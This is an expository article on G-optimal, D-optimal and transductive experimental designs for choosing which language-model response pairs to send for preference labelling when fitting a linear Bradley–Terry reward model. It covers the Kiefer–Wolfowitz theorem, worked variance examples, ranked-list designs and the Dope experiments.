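# G-optimal and transductive designs for choosing preference comparisons with uniform reward error

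## Comparisons, linear rewards and the variance of a predicted reward difference

Optimal design for preference comparisons means choosing which pairs of language model responses people should compare when the budget covers labels for only some of them. It is part of experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with allocating a limited number of measurements well. Here the measurements are people's choices between two responses, and they are used to fit a reward model, a function that scores how good a response is. A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices predicts some differences in quality accurately and others badly, depending largely on which pairs people compared. A G-optimal design allocates the labels to minimise the largest variance of a predicted reward difference over all the pairs available for labelling. A transductive design minimises the largest variance over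 a different set of pairs. Both aim for a small uniform reward error, which is the largest absolute error in any predicted difference over the relevant set.

### From choices to a reward model

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that already follows instructions produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. They collect choices because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators,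 a carefully prompted language model, or both.

Getting from choices to scores takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item i a positive worth πᵢ and sets the probability that i wins against j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley came to the subject through tests of taste and smell, where judges tire quickly and no measuring scale exists. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, from 1929, for chess. If the reward is the logarithm of the worth, the probability that response a beats response b on prompt x becomes

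P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A reward difference of 0 means that a wins half the time, a difference of 1 means that it wins about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

In one of Bradley's examples, a taste test of four variations of a product collected 372 judgments, but none compared the third variation with the fourth. The other comparisons give the four variations estimated worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that the third beats the fourth with probability 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62. The model can make this prediction because both were compared with the first and second variations. The prediction's reliability depends on how many judgments were collected for those linking pairs.

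Bradley and Terry's model has a separate worth for each item, which is of no use for a response that did not exist when the labels came in. The remedy is to make the reward a function of measurable features. In statistics A. Springall took this step by making the logarithm of the worth linear in a set of known variables, a form that, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* notes, lends itself to questions of optimal design. For language models the corresponding assumption is the linear reward

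r(x,a) = θᵀφ(x,a),

where φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response together, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The numbers typically come from inside a language model, for instance from its final hidden state after it has read the whole text. Liu and colleagues list typical sizes: d is 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Reward models used in practice can have the same form as the formula. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer, trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The assumption that the features φ are fixed is less realistic. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that φ is known and does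 not change, but acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI's InstructGPT could keep training φ while learning the reward. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) makes the same assumption in its main analysis. The theory therefore holds exactly for a linear layer on top of a frozen network, but is an approximation when developers train every layer, because the features used to choose the pairs are then not quite the same as those of the finished reward model.

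### Only differences enter the likelihood

Put the linear reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and the two feature lists merge into one:

P(a beats b) = σ(θᵀz), with z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b).

The vector z is the difference vector of the pair. The label ℓᵢ is 1 if the first response of pair i won and 0 if it lost. The log-likelihood of n labels is the sum of ℓᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ) + (1 − ℓᵢ) log σ(−θᵀzᵢ), and maximising it over θ is ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors. The likelihood depends on the features of the individual responses only through these differences. Swapping the two responses in a pair turns z into −z and ℓ into 1 − ℓ, which leaves the sum unchanged.

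Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine some parts of the reward, however many labels one collects. Suppose the true reward contains a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt, say because people rate all answers to pleasant questions more highly. Both responses receive the same f(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two rewards that differ only by such a term as equivalent, because they imply the same preferences. They also show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy (the rule by which a language model picks its responses) under the usual RLHF objective. Not knowing f(x) does no harm when the reward is used to rank answers to one prompt, but it matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example to find the questions on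 which a model does worst. Labellers could in principle compare responses to different prompts, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to such comparisons. RLHF data normally consist of pairs that share a prompt, however, and "response pair" means such a pair from here on.

The same limit appears in the linear algebra. If one coordinate of φ records the length of the prompt, that coordinate is zero in every difference vector, so the labels carry no information about its weight. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore restricts attention to the identifiable subspace, which in the linear case is the set of all linear combinations of the available difference vectors. Where a formula calls for the inverse of a matrix that is zero outside this subspace, the paper uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the positive eigenvalues and leaves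 the zero eigenvalues at zero. Every inverse below is a pseudoinverse of this kind.

For a direction with no information, the pseudoinverse gives a variance of zero, although the true variance is unbounded. The formula is therefore valid only for pairs whose difference vectors lie in the span of the difference vectors of the labelled pairs. Bradley's taste tests had to meet the same condition in another form. The comparisons had to connect all the products, because the reward difference between two groups is undetermined if no comparisons link them.

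### Query set, target set, design

The query set Q contains the difference vector z of each pair that could be sent to labellers. Query sets are large because responses are easy to generate. In one synthetic experiment, Han and colleagues generated 16 responses for each of 200 prompts, which makes 120 pairs per prompt and 24,000 in total, to learn a reward with 12 features. According to Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the usual practice is to pick two responses per prompt at random and send them to labellers.

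The target set Y contains the pairs whose reward differences we need to predict accurately, and each pair has a difference vector y. The target set may be the same as the query set, a part of it, or a different set. A target pair doesn't need a label, just as Bradley's third and fourth products didn't need to be compared directly.

A design λ is a probability distribution over the query set, and λ(z) is the share of the labels that goes to pair z. With 1,000 labels and λ(z) = 0.02, pair z gets twenty labels. These should come from twenty different annotators if possible, since independence is assumed in the calculations. The shares rarely give whole numbers of labels, so Han and colleagues draw the pairs at random from λ. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, also start with shares of the labels, but for a real pool they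 allow each pair at most one label and round the optimal weights to a list of distinct pairs.

The information matrix of a design is the weighted sum

V(λ) = Σ λ(z) z zᵀ over all z in Q.

For any direction u, the number uᵀV(λ)u is the average of (uᵀz)² over the labels, so it measures how strongly the labelled pairs differ along u. For difference vectors in a given direction, a pair's contribution grows with the square of the vector's length. If all labels carry the same noise, a hundred labels on a pair with a difference vector of length 0.1 provide as much information as one label on a pair with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Scheid and colleagues conclude that two responses lying close together in feature space make a poor comparison for learning the reward, even if both are excellent.

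### The variance of a predicted difference

The link from V(λ) to accuracy is easiest to see if labellers report a number instead of a choice. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) includes a case of this kind, in which people give noisy scores to single items and least squares recovers the weights. Suppose, then, that for each pair i the labeller states the reward difference with some error,

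sᵢ = θᵀzᵢ + εᵢ,

where the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Least squares picks the estimate θ̂ that minimises the sum of (sᵢ − θᵀzᵢ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ) θ̂ = Σ zᵢsᵢ.

If the labels follow the design, the matrix on the left is nV(λ). Substituting the expression for sᵢ leaves the true weights plus an error term:

θ̂ = θ + (nV(λ))⁻¹ Σ zᵢεᵢ.

The errors are independent with unit variance, so the covariance matrix of Σ zᵢεᵢ is again nV(λ). One of the two inverses around it cancels, and the covariance matrix of θ̂ is V(λ)⁻¹/n. The predicted reward difference for a target pair is yᵀθ̂, and its variance is

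Var(yᵀθ̂) = yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y / n.

The numerator is the variance factor of the pair y. Noise with variance s² instead of one multiplies the result for every pair by s², so it doesn't change which design is best. Real labels are yes or no, which changes the formula. As shown later, the information matrix then weights each pair by how informative its label is, and that weight depends on the unknown θ.

For example, suppose each response has two features, accuracy and politeness, and the query set holds two pairs. The responses in the first pair differ only in accuracy, with z₁ = (1, 0), and those in the second differ only in politeness, with z₂ = (0, 1). If 100 labels are split evenly between the pairs, the information matrix is diagonal, with both entries equal to 0.5. Its inverse has diagonal entries of 2, so both predicted differences have variance 2/100 = 0.02. If 90 labels go to the accuracy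 pair and 10 to the politeness pair, the inverse has diagonal entries 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, and the variances are about 0.011 and 0.1.

| Target pair | Variance, 50/50 split | Variance, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, y = (1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Politeness only, y = (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Both equally, y = (1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| Mostly accuracy, y = (1, 0.1) | 0.020 | 0.012 |

The 90/10 split nearly halves the variance for the accuracy pair but multiplies the variance for the politeness pair by five. Bringing the politeness pair back to 0.02 under this split would take 500 labels instead of 100. The last two rows show pairs that nobody labels. The even split gives a clearly lower variance for a response that is better on both counts, while the 90/10 split gives a lower variance for one that is much more accurate and only slightly more polite.

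### Fixing the design before any label arrives

The formula yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y/n depends only on the shares, the number of labels, and the difference vectors, which are known as soon as the responses exist. The whole table above could therefore be computed before anyone had answered a question. This makes it possible to search for the best λ, send out the complete list of pairs, and fit the reward model once when the answers come back, as Scheid and colleagues do.

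Choosing every pair in advance suits the way labelling works. Scheid and colleagues call it impractical to wait for the labellers' verdict on one pair before choosing the next, and Han and colleagues observe that teams often assemble preference datasets in batches because coordinating annotators is expensive. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same problem with querying a person in every round, and adds that many people can answer the queries in a batch in parallel. Fixing the pairs also has a statistical advantage, because the derivation treats the vectors zᵢ as fixed. If early answers influence the choice of later pairs, the zᵢ depend on the errors εᵢ and the cancellation no longer holds as written. The confidence interval that Zhao and Jun (2026) use for logistic labels in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also requires that the choice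 of pairs not depend on the answers. However, a design fixed in advance cannot use what the first labels reveal, such as that one response is plainly the worst of its group.

The formula does not specify which vectors y to put into it, so someone must decide which pairs need a small variance before anyone can call a design good. Bradley noted that balanced experiments are more efficient when there is equal interest in all the comparisons. In the example, an even split is right for someone who cares equally about accuracy and politeness, but wrong for someone whose language model will only have to choose between responses like those in the last row of the table. A pool of 24,000 pairs contains many that no trained model will face and may lack some that a trained model will face.

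## The worst-case criterion and why it coincides with D-optimality

Someone who does not yet know which comparisons will matter can ask for a small variance on all of them. The target set is then the query set itself, and a design is as good as the variance factor of its worst pair,

g(λ) = max zᵀV(λ)⁻¹z over all z in Q.

A G-optimal design minimises g. With n labels of unit noise, the largest variance of any predicted difference in the pool is g(λ)/n, so the design makes this variance as small as possible. In the accuracy and politeness example, the even split has g(λ) = 2 and the 90/10 split has g(λ) = 10.

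The function g is awkward to minimise directly, because it has a kink wherever one pair takes over from another as the worst. A D-optimal design maximises a smooth function instead:

f(λ) = log det V(λ).

The determinant of V(λ) measures how precisely we can estimate the weights from the labels. The covariance matrix of θ̂ is V(λ)⁻¹/n, so the region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det V(λ). A D-optimal design minimizes that volume, without regard to any particular prediction.

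From here on, d is the dimension of the space spanned by the difference vectors in Q, which equals the number of features unless the labels cannot identify some direction. The determinant is the product of the d eigenvalues that belong to this space. If a design leaves part of this space without labels, we set g = ∞ and f = −∞, since the variance formula does not hold there.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington compare G- and D-optimality with two other common criteria. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, and E-optimality minimises the largest variance in any direction of unit length. Both A and E depend on the units of the features. If a developer multiplies one feature by ten, the best design under A or E generally changes. The best designs under G and D do not, because the variance factor of every pair stays the same and log det V shifts by the same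 constant for every design. This invariance is an advantage when the features come from a hidden layer of a language model, where the scale of a coordinate has no inherent meaning.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The G-criterion concerns predictions and the D-criterion concerns weights, and there is no obvious reason why one design should be best for both. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved in four pages that it is. In the notation used here, these three conditions on a design λ* are equivalent:

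- λ* maximises log det V(λ).
- λ* minimises g(λ).
- g(λ*) = d.

*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the result as a link between optimality in parameter space and optimality in observation space. The last condition is perhaps the most surprising, because it gives the best worst-case factor before anyone has searched for a design. Han and colleagues' synthetic pool has 24,000 pairs and 12 features. If the pairs span all 12 dimensions, the best worst-case factor is 12, and 1,200 labels with unit noise reduce the variance for every pair to 0.01 or less. The factor would still be 12 if the pool had another million pairs described by the same features.

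The proof needs only a little linear algebra. Take any design, multiply each pair's variance factor by its share of the labels, and add up:

Σ λ(z) zᵀV⁻¹z = Σ λ(z) tr(V⁻¹zzᵀ) = tr(V⁻¹V) = d.

The average factor is therefore d for every design. For the 90/10 split, it is 0.9 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The maximum factor, g(λ), is at least the average, so g(λ) ≥ d.

Next, consider what a small extra share t for pair z does to the determinant. The information matrix becomes V + t zzᵀ, and a standard identity gives

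det(V + t zzᵀ) = det V × (1 + t zᵀV⁻¹z).

The log determinant increases at rate zᵀV⁻¹z at t = 0, which is the variance factor again, so the gradient of log det V is the list of all the variance factors. The two criteria are connected because an extra label raises the determinant most when it goes to the pair whose reward difference is least certain.

Now let λ* be D-optimal, and divert a small share ε of all the labels to a single pair z. Scaling down the existing shares lowers log det V at rate d, the average factor, and the new labels raise it at the rate of z's own factor. The net rate is

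zᵀV(λ*)⁻¹z − d.

If this were positive for some pair, shifting labels to that pair would increase the determinant, and λ* would not be optimal. So no factor exceeds d. Since g is never below d, we have g(λ*) = d, and λ* is also G-optimal.

For the converse, suppose a design λ has g(λ) = d. Moving from λ towards any other design η changes log det V at the rate Σ η(z) zᵀV(λ)⁻¹z − d. The sum is an average of numbers no larger than d, so the rate is zero or negative. Since log det V is concave in the shares, λ maximizes it, so λ is D-optimal. A finite pool always has a D-optimal design, so the minimum of g is exactly d. Every G-optimal design attains this minimum and is therefore D-optimal.

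At the optimum the average factor is d and none is larger, so every pair that receives labels has a factor of exactly d. The labelled pairs are therefore the least certain in the pool, though some unlabelled pairs may be equally uncertain. No pair gets more than 1/d of the labels, because a pair's own labels keep its factor at or below 1/λ(z), and a factor of d then requires λ(z) to be at most 1/d. An optimal design that uses exactly d pairs must therefore give each an equal share, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend using this fact to construct designs. They also prove that all optimal designs have the same information matrix, so each pair in the pool has the same variance under every optimal design, even if the designs label different pairs.

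### The smallest ellipsoid around the pool

The vectors x with xᵀV(λ*)⁻¹x ≤ d form an ellipsoid centred on the origin. By the theorem, it contains every difference vector in the pool, and the labelled pairs lie on its surface. It is the smallest centred ellipsoid that contains the pool. Any other centred ellipsoid can be written as xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ d, and its volume grows with det M. If it contains the pool, the average of zᵀM⁻¹z under λ* is at most d, so tr(M⁻¹V(λ*)) ≤ d. The d eigenvalues of M⁻¹V(λ*) are positive and their arithmetic mean is at most 1. Their geometric mean is therefore also at most 1, so det V(λ*) ≤ det M.

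Centring the ellipsoid at the origin is natural for comparisons because swapping the responses turns z into −z, so the pool is in effect a cloud of points symmetric about the origin. The ellipsoid touches the cloud at its extremes, and an optimal design labels pairs there. It does not label pairs well inside the ellipsoid, whose responses are nearly alike or differ in a way that some other pair shows more strongly.

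Some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so if an optimal design uses more pairs than that, their matrices zzᵀ are linearly dependent. Then there are numbers v(z), not all zero, with Σ v(z) zzᵀ = 0. Multiplying by V⁻¹ and taking the trace gives d Σ v(z) = 0, since every labelled pair has factor zᵀV⁻¹z = d. We can therefore add a multiple of v to the shares without changing their total or the information matrix, and choose the multiple so that one share reaches zero and its pair drops out. Repeating this reduces the number of pairs to at most d(d+1)/2.

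With 12 features, the bound is 78 pairs, out of a pool that may hold 24,000. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it is about 8.4 million, which is too large to be useful. Approximate designs need far fewer pairs. According to the University of Washington notes, a number proportional to d is enough to come within a constant factor of the best worst-case value.

### Testing and improving a design

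*The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the theorem can also be used to check a design without comparing it to any other. Kiefer and Wolfowitz suggest guessing the general form of the solution, maximising the determinant within that family, and then checking whether the worst factor equals the number of parameters. If it does, no design outside the family is better.

The test is also useful for suboptimal designs. Because log det V is concave, its value at λ is at most g(λ) − d below the maximum. We can compute this bound in one pass over the pool without knowing the maximum. The ratio g(λ)/d is easier to interpret when setting a labelling budget, since a design with g(λ) = 1.1d needs 10% more labels than an optimal one to guarantee the same worst-case bound.

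The Frank–Wolfe algorithm turns the test into a search. It starts from any design that spans the space, computes the variance factor of every pair in the pool, and finds the largest, g. It then moves the share

γ = (g − d) / (d(g − 1))

to that pair and scales all the other shares down by 1 − γ. This value of γ gives the largest determinant obtainable by shifting labels to that pair. In the version in the University of Washington notes, the search stops once g is no more than 2d, at the price of at most twice as many labels as necessary. Until then each step raises log det V by at least 1/8, which limits the number of steps.

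According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Whittle in 1973 and Kiefer in 1974 generalised the theorem to a wide class of convex criteria, for which a design is optimal if no small shift of the shares improves it. The best worst-case factor is d when the target set is the query set. If the two sets differ, the factor is not d in general, and maximising the determinant no longer finds it.

The shares have to be converted to whole numbers of labels. For a fixed n, the best whole-number allocation can differ between the two criteria and is often hard to find. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that an allocation derived from λ* is within a factor of 1 + O(1/n) of the best. Rounding every positive share up adds at most d(d+1)/2 labels. With 12 features this is at most 78 labels, which is negligible in a budget of 10,000, but the addition matters when the design contains more distinct pairs than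 the budget has labels.

### K responses to one prompt

Suppose a single prompt has K responses and nothing is known about how similar they are. Each response then gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others (one-hot features). The weight θₖ is the reward of response k, and the model is the original Bradley–Terry model. There are K features, but adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change any comparison, so d = K − 1.

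The difference vector of responses j and k has a 1 in position j and a −1 in position k. Adding up zzᵀ over all K(K−1)/2 pairs gives KI − J, where I is the identity matrix and J the matrix of ones. With equal shares the information matrix is

V = 2/(K−1) × (I − J/K).

The matrix in brackets projects onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero, which include every difference vector z. The pseudoinverse therefore multiplies z by (K−1)/2, and since zᵀz = 2, every pair has variance factor K − 1. This equals d, so by the theorem no other design has a lower worst case. The support bound d(d+1)/2 here equals K(K−1)/2, the number of pairs, so the bound cannot be lowered in general.

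A common alternative is to compare every other response with one reference response, such as the answer of an existing model. Each of these K − 1 pairs then gets a share of 1/(K−1) and has a factor of K − 1, the same as before. For two responses that are not the reference, the predicted difference comes from subtracting two independent estimates, so their variances add and the factor is 2(K−1). The reference design therefore needs twice as many labels to give the same guarantee for every pair.

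The case K = 3 with 300 labels shows where the difference comes from. Under the even split, each pair gets 100 labels. The direct comparisons of responses 2 and 3 alone give a variance of 1/100. Their comparisons with response 1 give a second, independent estimate with a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 2/100. Combining the two estimates adds their precisions, 100 + 50 = 150, so the variance is 1/150, or 2/300, and by symmetry it is the same for the other pairs. Under the reference design, responses 2 and 3 each get 150 comparisons with response 1 and none with each other.

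| Pair | Labels, even split | Variance, even split | Labels, reference design | Variance, reference design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 2/300 | 150 | 2/300 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 2/300 | 150 | 2/300 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 2/300 | 0 | 4/300 |

Each reference pair's reward difference is estimated just as precisely with 50 fewer labels, because the labels comparing responses 2 and 3 make up for the loss.

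The matrices give the same factors. For the even split, V has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, with eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0. It is its own pseudoinverse and leaves every difference vector unchanged, so each factor is zᵀz = 2. For the reference design, V has rows (1, −½, −½), (−½, ½, 0) and (−½, 0, ½), with eigenvalues 3/2, 1/2 and 0. The vector (0, 1, −1) belongs to the eigenvalue 1/2, so its factor is 2/(1/2) = 4. The determinants over the nonzero eigenvalues are 1 for the even split and 0.75 for the reference design. A single Frank–Wolfe step from the reference design, with g = 4 and d = 2, moves (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 1/3 of the weight to the pair of responses 2 and 3, which produces the even split.

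Away from the optimum, the two criteria can disagree. For K = 4, a chain design compares response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4, giving each pair a third of the labels. It has the same determinant as the reference design, 4/27, but its worst factor is 9 instead of 6 because the errors of three comparisons accumulate between the two ends. The even split has a determinant of 8/27 and a worst factor of 3. A choice between two suboptimal designs should therefore be based on g rather than the determinant.

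*Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) gives an example of the same pattern from product testing. One of its designs is for products with four two-level attributes, using a 15-parameter model that includes the attributes and all their interactions. The variance function equals 15 for every type of pair, whether the products differ in one attribute or all four, so the design is D-optimal by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. The four attributes define 16 products, and including all interactions lets each product's worth vary freely, so this is the one-hot case with K = 16.

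With many prompts, one-hot features require many labels. Han and colleagues' pool has 200 prompts with 16 responses each, so giving each response its own reward would make d = 200 × 15 = 3,000 instead of 12. Sharing 12 features across prompts cuts the number of labels needed for the same variance by a factor of 250. But this reduction depends on the linear reward being right. If people also care about something the 12 features omit, the predictions contain an error that the variance factor doesn't include and that more labels won't remove.

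### Ranked lists

Labellers sometimes rank several responses in one sitting instead of choosing between two. The query is then a whole list, and a design decides how often to ask about each one. Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, generalise the theorem to this case. Suppose there are L prompts with K responses each. For list i, put the difference vectors of all K(K−1)/2 pairs side by side as the columns of a matrix Aᵢ. With λ(i) as the share of queries for list i, the information matrix is Σ λ(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ, and the worst-case criterion becomes

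g(λ) = maxᵢ tr(AᵢᵀV(λ)⁻¹Aᵢ),

the largest sum of variance factors within any one list. Their theorem has the same form as the original: a design minimises g if and only if it maximises log det V, and if and only if g = d. At most d(d+1)/2 lists need a positive share. The proof is the one above with zᵀV⁻¹z replaced by the trace.

A design over lists can select different prompts from a design over individual responses. The conference poster for *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* shows this in an example with four prompts of two answers each. The ordinary D-optimal design over single feature vectors samples prompts 1, 3 and 4, while the list design samples prompts 2, 3 and 4.

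Dope, short for D-optimal preference elicitation, is the algorithm built on the theorem. It computes the design that maximises log det V and draws n lists at random according to their shares. A labeller ranks the responses in each drawn list. Dope then estimates θ by maximum likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, Dope sorts every list by predicted reward, including those no labeller saw. In a second version, the labeller scores each response numerically, the columns of Aᵢ are the feature vectors themselves, and least squares replaces maximum likelihood.

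For numerical scores, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of squared prediction errors in the worst list is of order

(d² + d log(1/δ)) / n.

One factor of d in the d² bound comes from the design, which holds the variance sum of each list to d/n. The other comes from bounding the error of the whole weight vector in all directions at once, which a finite pool doesn't require. For a finite number of feature vectors, the bound improves to order d/n times the logarithm of their number. The University of Washington notes show that the squared error is at most 2d log(2N/δ)/n for all N vectors simultaneously, ignoring the few extra labels needed for rounding. With d = 36, N = 2,000, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.8, compared with about 22 using the constants in the proof of the d² bound.

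For rankings the bound has an additional factor of K⁶, which is 64 for pairs and 15,625 for lists of five. This makes the bound much larger for longer lists, even though a ranking of five responses carries more information than a single comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect the dependence on K is not tight, and in their simulations the ranking loss generally fell slightly as the lists got longer. They believe Dope is close to optimal but do not prove a matching lower bound.

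*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) gives a bound of the same order for pairwise choices, in a setting where a planner asks electricity consumers which of two energy allocations they prefer. After n questions to a consumer, the error in any predicted cost difference is at most of order d√(log(1/δ)/n), up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of features, d, but not on the number of possible allocations, which may be infinite.

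Uniform sampling has no such guarantee. In a counterexample by Mukherjee and colleagues, every prompt has two responses. Their features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in every prompt except the last, where they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the last prompt gives information about the second feature. With L = 1,000 prompts and labellers comparing the responses, uniform sampling gives the last prompt one label in a thousand, so its variance factor is 1,000. The optimal design gives half the labels to that prompt and splits the other half among the rest, which makes the factor 2 for every pair. It therefore needs only 1/500 as many labels to reach the same worst-case variance.

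Whether that is a good use of labels depends on what the odd prompt is. If the other 999 concern spelling and this one is a request for help with self-harm, predicting it accurately may be worth half the labels. If it is odd because one of its responses is garbled text, those labels are wasted. The G-criterion doesn't distinguish these cases because it treats every pair in the pool as equally important. Anyone using such a design should therefore check the pairs with the largest shares before sending them out for labeling.

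*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies a G-optimal design to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If all comparisons come from the initial model's responses, the error in the worst case grows with a coverage term, which is large when those responses rarely vary in the ways that matter for the desired model. Developers can compute the design before training. A sampler based on it removes this dependence, and DPO then converges in two rounds. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy that is log-linear in fixed features.

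### The Dope experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope in 2024 on two synthetic problems and two public datasets, averaging over 100 runs. They measured ranking loss, the number of wrongly ordered pairs per list. They compared it mainly with uniform sampling and APO, the method from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, which greedily reduces the largest error among pairs. Two other baselines represented each list by the average of its feature vectors. One computed an optimal design over these averages, and the other clustered them and sampled the cluster centres.

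The synthetic problems had 400 questions with four answers each and 36 features. With numerical scores, Dope's loss fell fastest, but uniform sampling came close. With rankings, Dope needed 60 queries to match the loss that the best competitors reached with 100.

The gains were larger on real text. One experiment used 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with five answers written by models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The team compressed the 768-dimensional text embeddings of questions and answers to ten dimensions each and multiplied these together to get 100 features. Dope needed 150 queries to match APO's result with 500. A second experiment used 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each and 36 features. There, Dope needed 300 queries to match what the best competitors achieved with 1,000.

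The team simulated the answers in these tests from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to each dataset's existing preferences. The linear reward was therefore exactly right by construction, which real labellers would not guarantee. The team left training an actual reward model for a language model to future work. Their reductions are also specific to these pools. Uniform sampling does well when the feature vectors already cover the space evenly, and anyone can check this in advance by dividing the uniform design's g by d.

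Finding the design took only about 5 seconds for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800. Computing time becomes a problem when the algorithm may also choose which responses to put in a list, because 100 responses can form more than 75 million lists of five. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a randomised Frank–Wolfe algorithm that searches for the next list within a random selection of candidates instead of the full set.

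For choices and rankings, the information in a label depends on the unknown θ. Dope replaces this dependence with a worst-case constant, so V does not depend on θ. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this weakness by comparing Dope with a design that uses some labels to make a first estimate of θ and then optimises for that estimate. With 500 pairwise choices in total, the maximum prediction error was 15.8 for Dope. For the two-stage design, it was 100.4 with 100 first-stage labels and 19.8 with 400. A design computed from the true θ, which is unknown in practice, reached 9.2. The differences in ranking loss were much smaller: 0.107 for Dope, 0.104 for the two-stage design with 400 first-stage labels, and 0.092 for the design using the true θ.

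Prediction error and ranking loss can diverge like this because a prediction may be far off and still have the right sign. For numerical scores, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the probability of ordering a pair wrongly by 2 exp(−Δ²n/(8d)), where Δ is the true reward difference. With 36 features and 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.06 for Δ = 1 but 0.84 for Δ = 0.5. Close pairs therefore account for most of the possible mistakes, and the team acknowledge that a design that minimises the largest prediction error may not be the best for ranking. The ranking loss counts a mistake between the fourth and fifth answers as heavily as one between the first and second, though only the latter changes which answer ranks first.

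## Transductive designs: when the target differs from what can be asked

Someone who only wants to know which response is best does not need accurate predictions for the pairs among the rest. The target set Y is then smaller than the query set Q. In other cases it contains pairs that nobody can send to labellers. Either way, the best achievable worst-case factor is

ρ(Y) = min over designs λ on Q of max yᵀV(λ)⁻¹y over all y in Y.

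The labels still come from Q, so V(λ) is unchanged, and only the vectors in the maximum change. A transductive design attains the minimum, ρ(Y). With n labels of unit noise, the variance of every estimated target difference is then at most ρ(Y)/n. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem gives ρ(Q) = d, but for other targets the value depends on how Y lies relative to Q.

### From extrapolation to transductive bandits

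*Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà, 2019) describes an early case, in which Hoel and Levine worked out where between −1 and 1 to measure a polynomial in order to predict its value at a point outside that interval. For a straight line and the point 2, the best design takes a quarter of the measurements at −1 and three quarters at 1, which gives a variance factor of 4. For a parabola, the shares are 1/7 at −1, 3/7 at 0 and 3/7 at 1, and the factor is 49. The G-optimal designs use the same points with equal shares, and their factors at the point 2 are 5 and 57. Knowing the target saves some measurements, but predicting far outside the measured range still takes many.

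Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006) introduced the word "transductive" to experimental design in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*. They objected that the classical criteria measure the precision of the weights, whereas a user who already has the test data cares about predictions on those data. Their criterion is the average variance of the predictions, not the largest, and it includes a penalty on large weights. They allow the test set to differ from the candidates but, for simplicity, assume the two are the same.

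One experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to the general case. A film recommender has to ask new users about a few films before it can predict their other ratings. The researchers chose the questions from the 100 most popular of 1,648 films and measured the error on films outside the questionnaire. Asking about the most popular films was no better than asking at random, because nearly everyone rates those films highly. All the experimental designs did better than these two methods, but the transductive design did only about as well as a classical A-optimal design. The transductive design had a clear advantage in sorting newsgroup posts by topic. With ten labelled posts, it reached an AUC (the probability of ranking a post on the topic above one off it) of 90.2%, against 77.0% for random selection.

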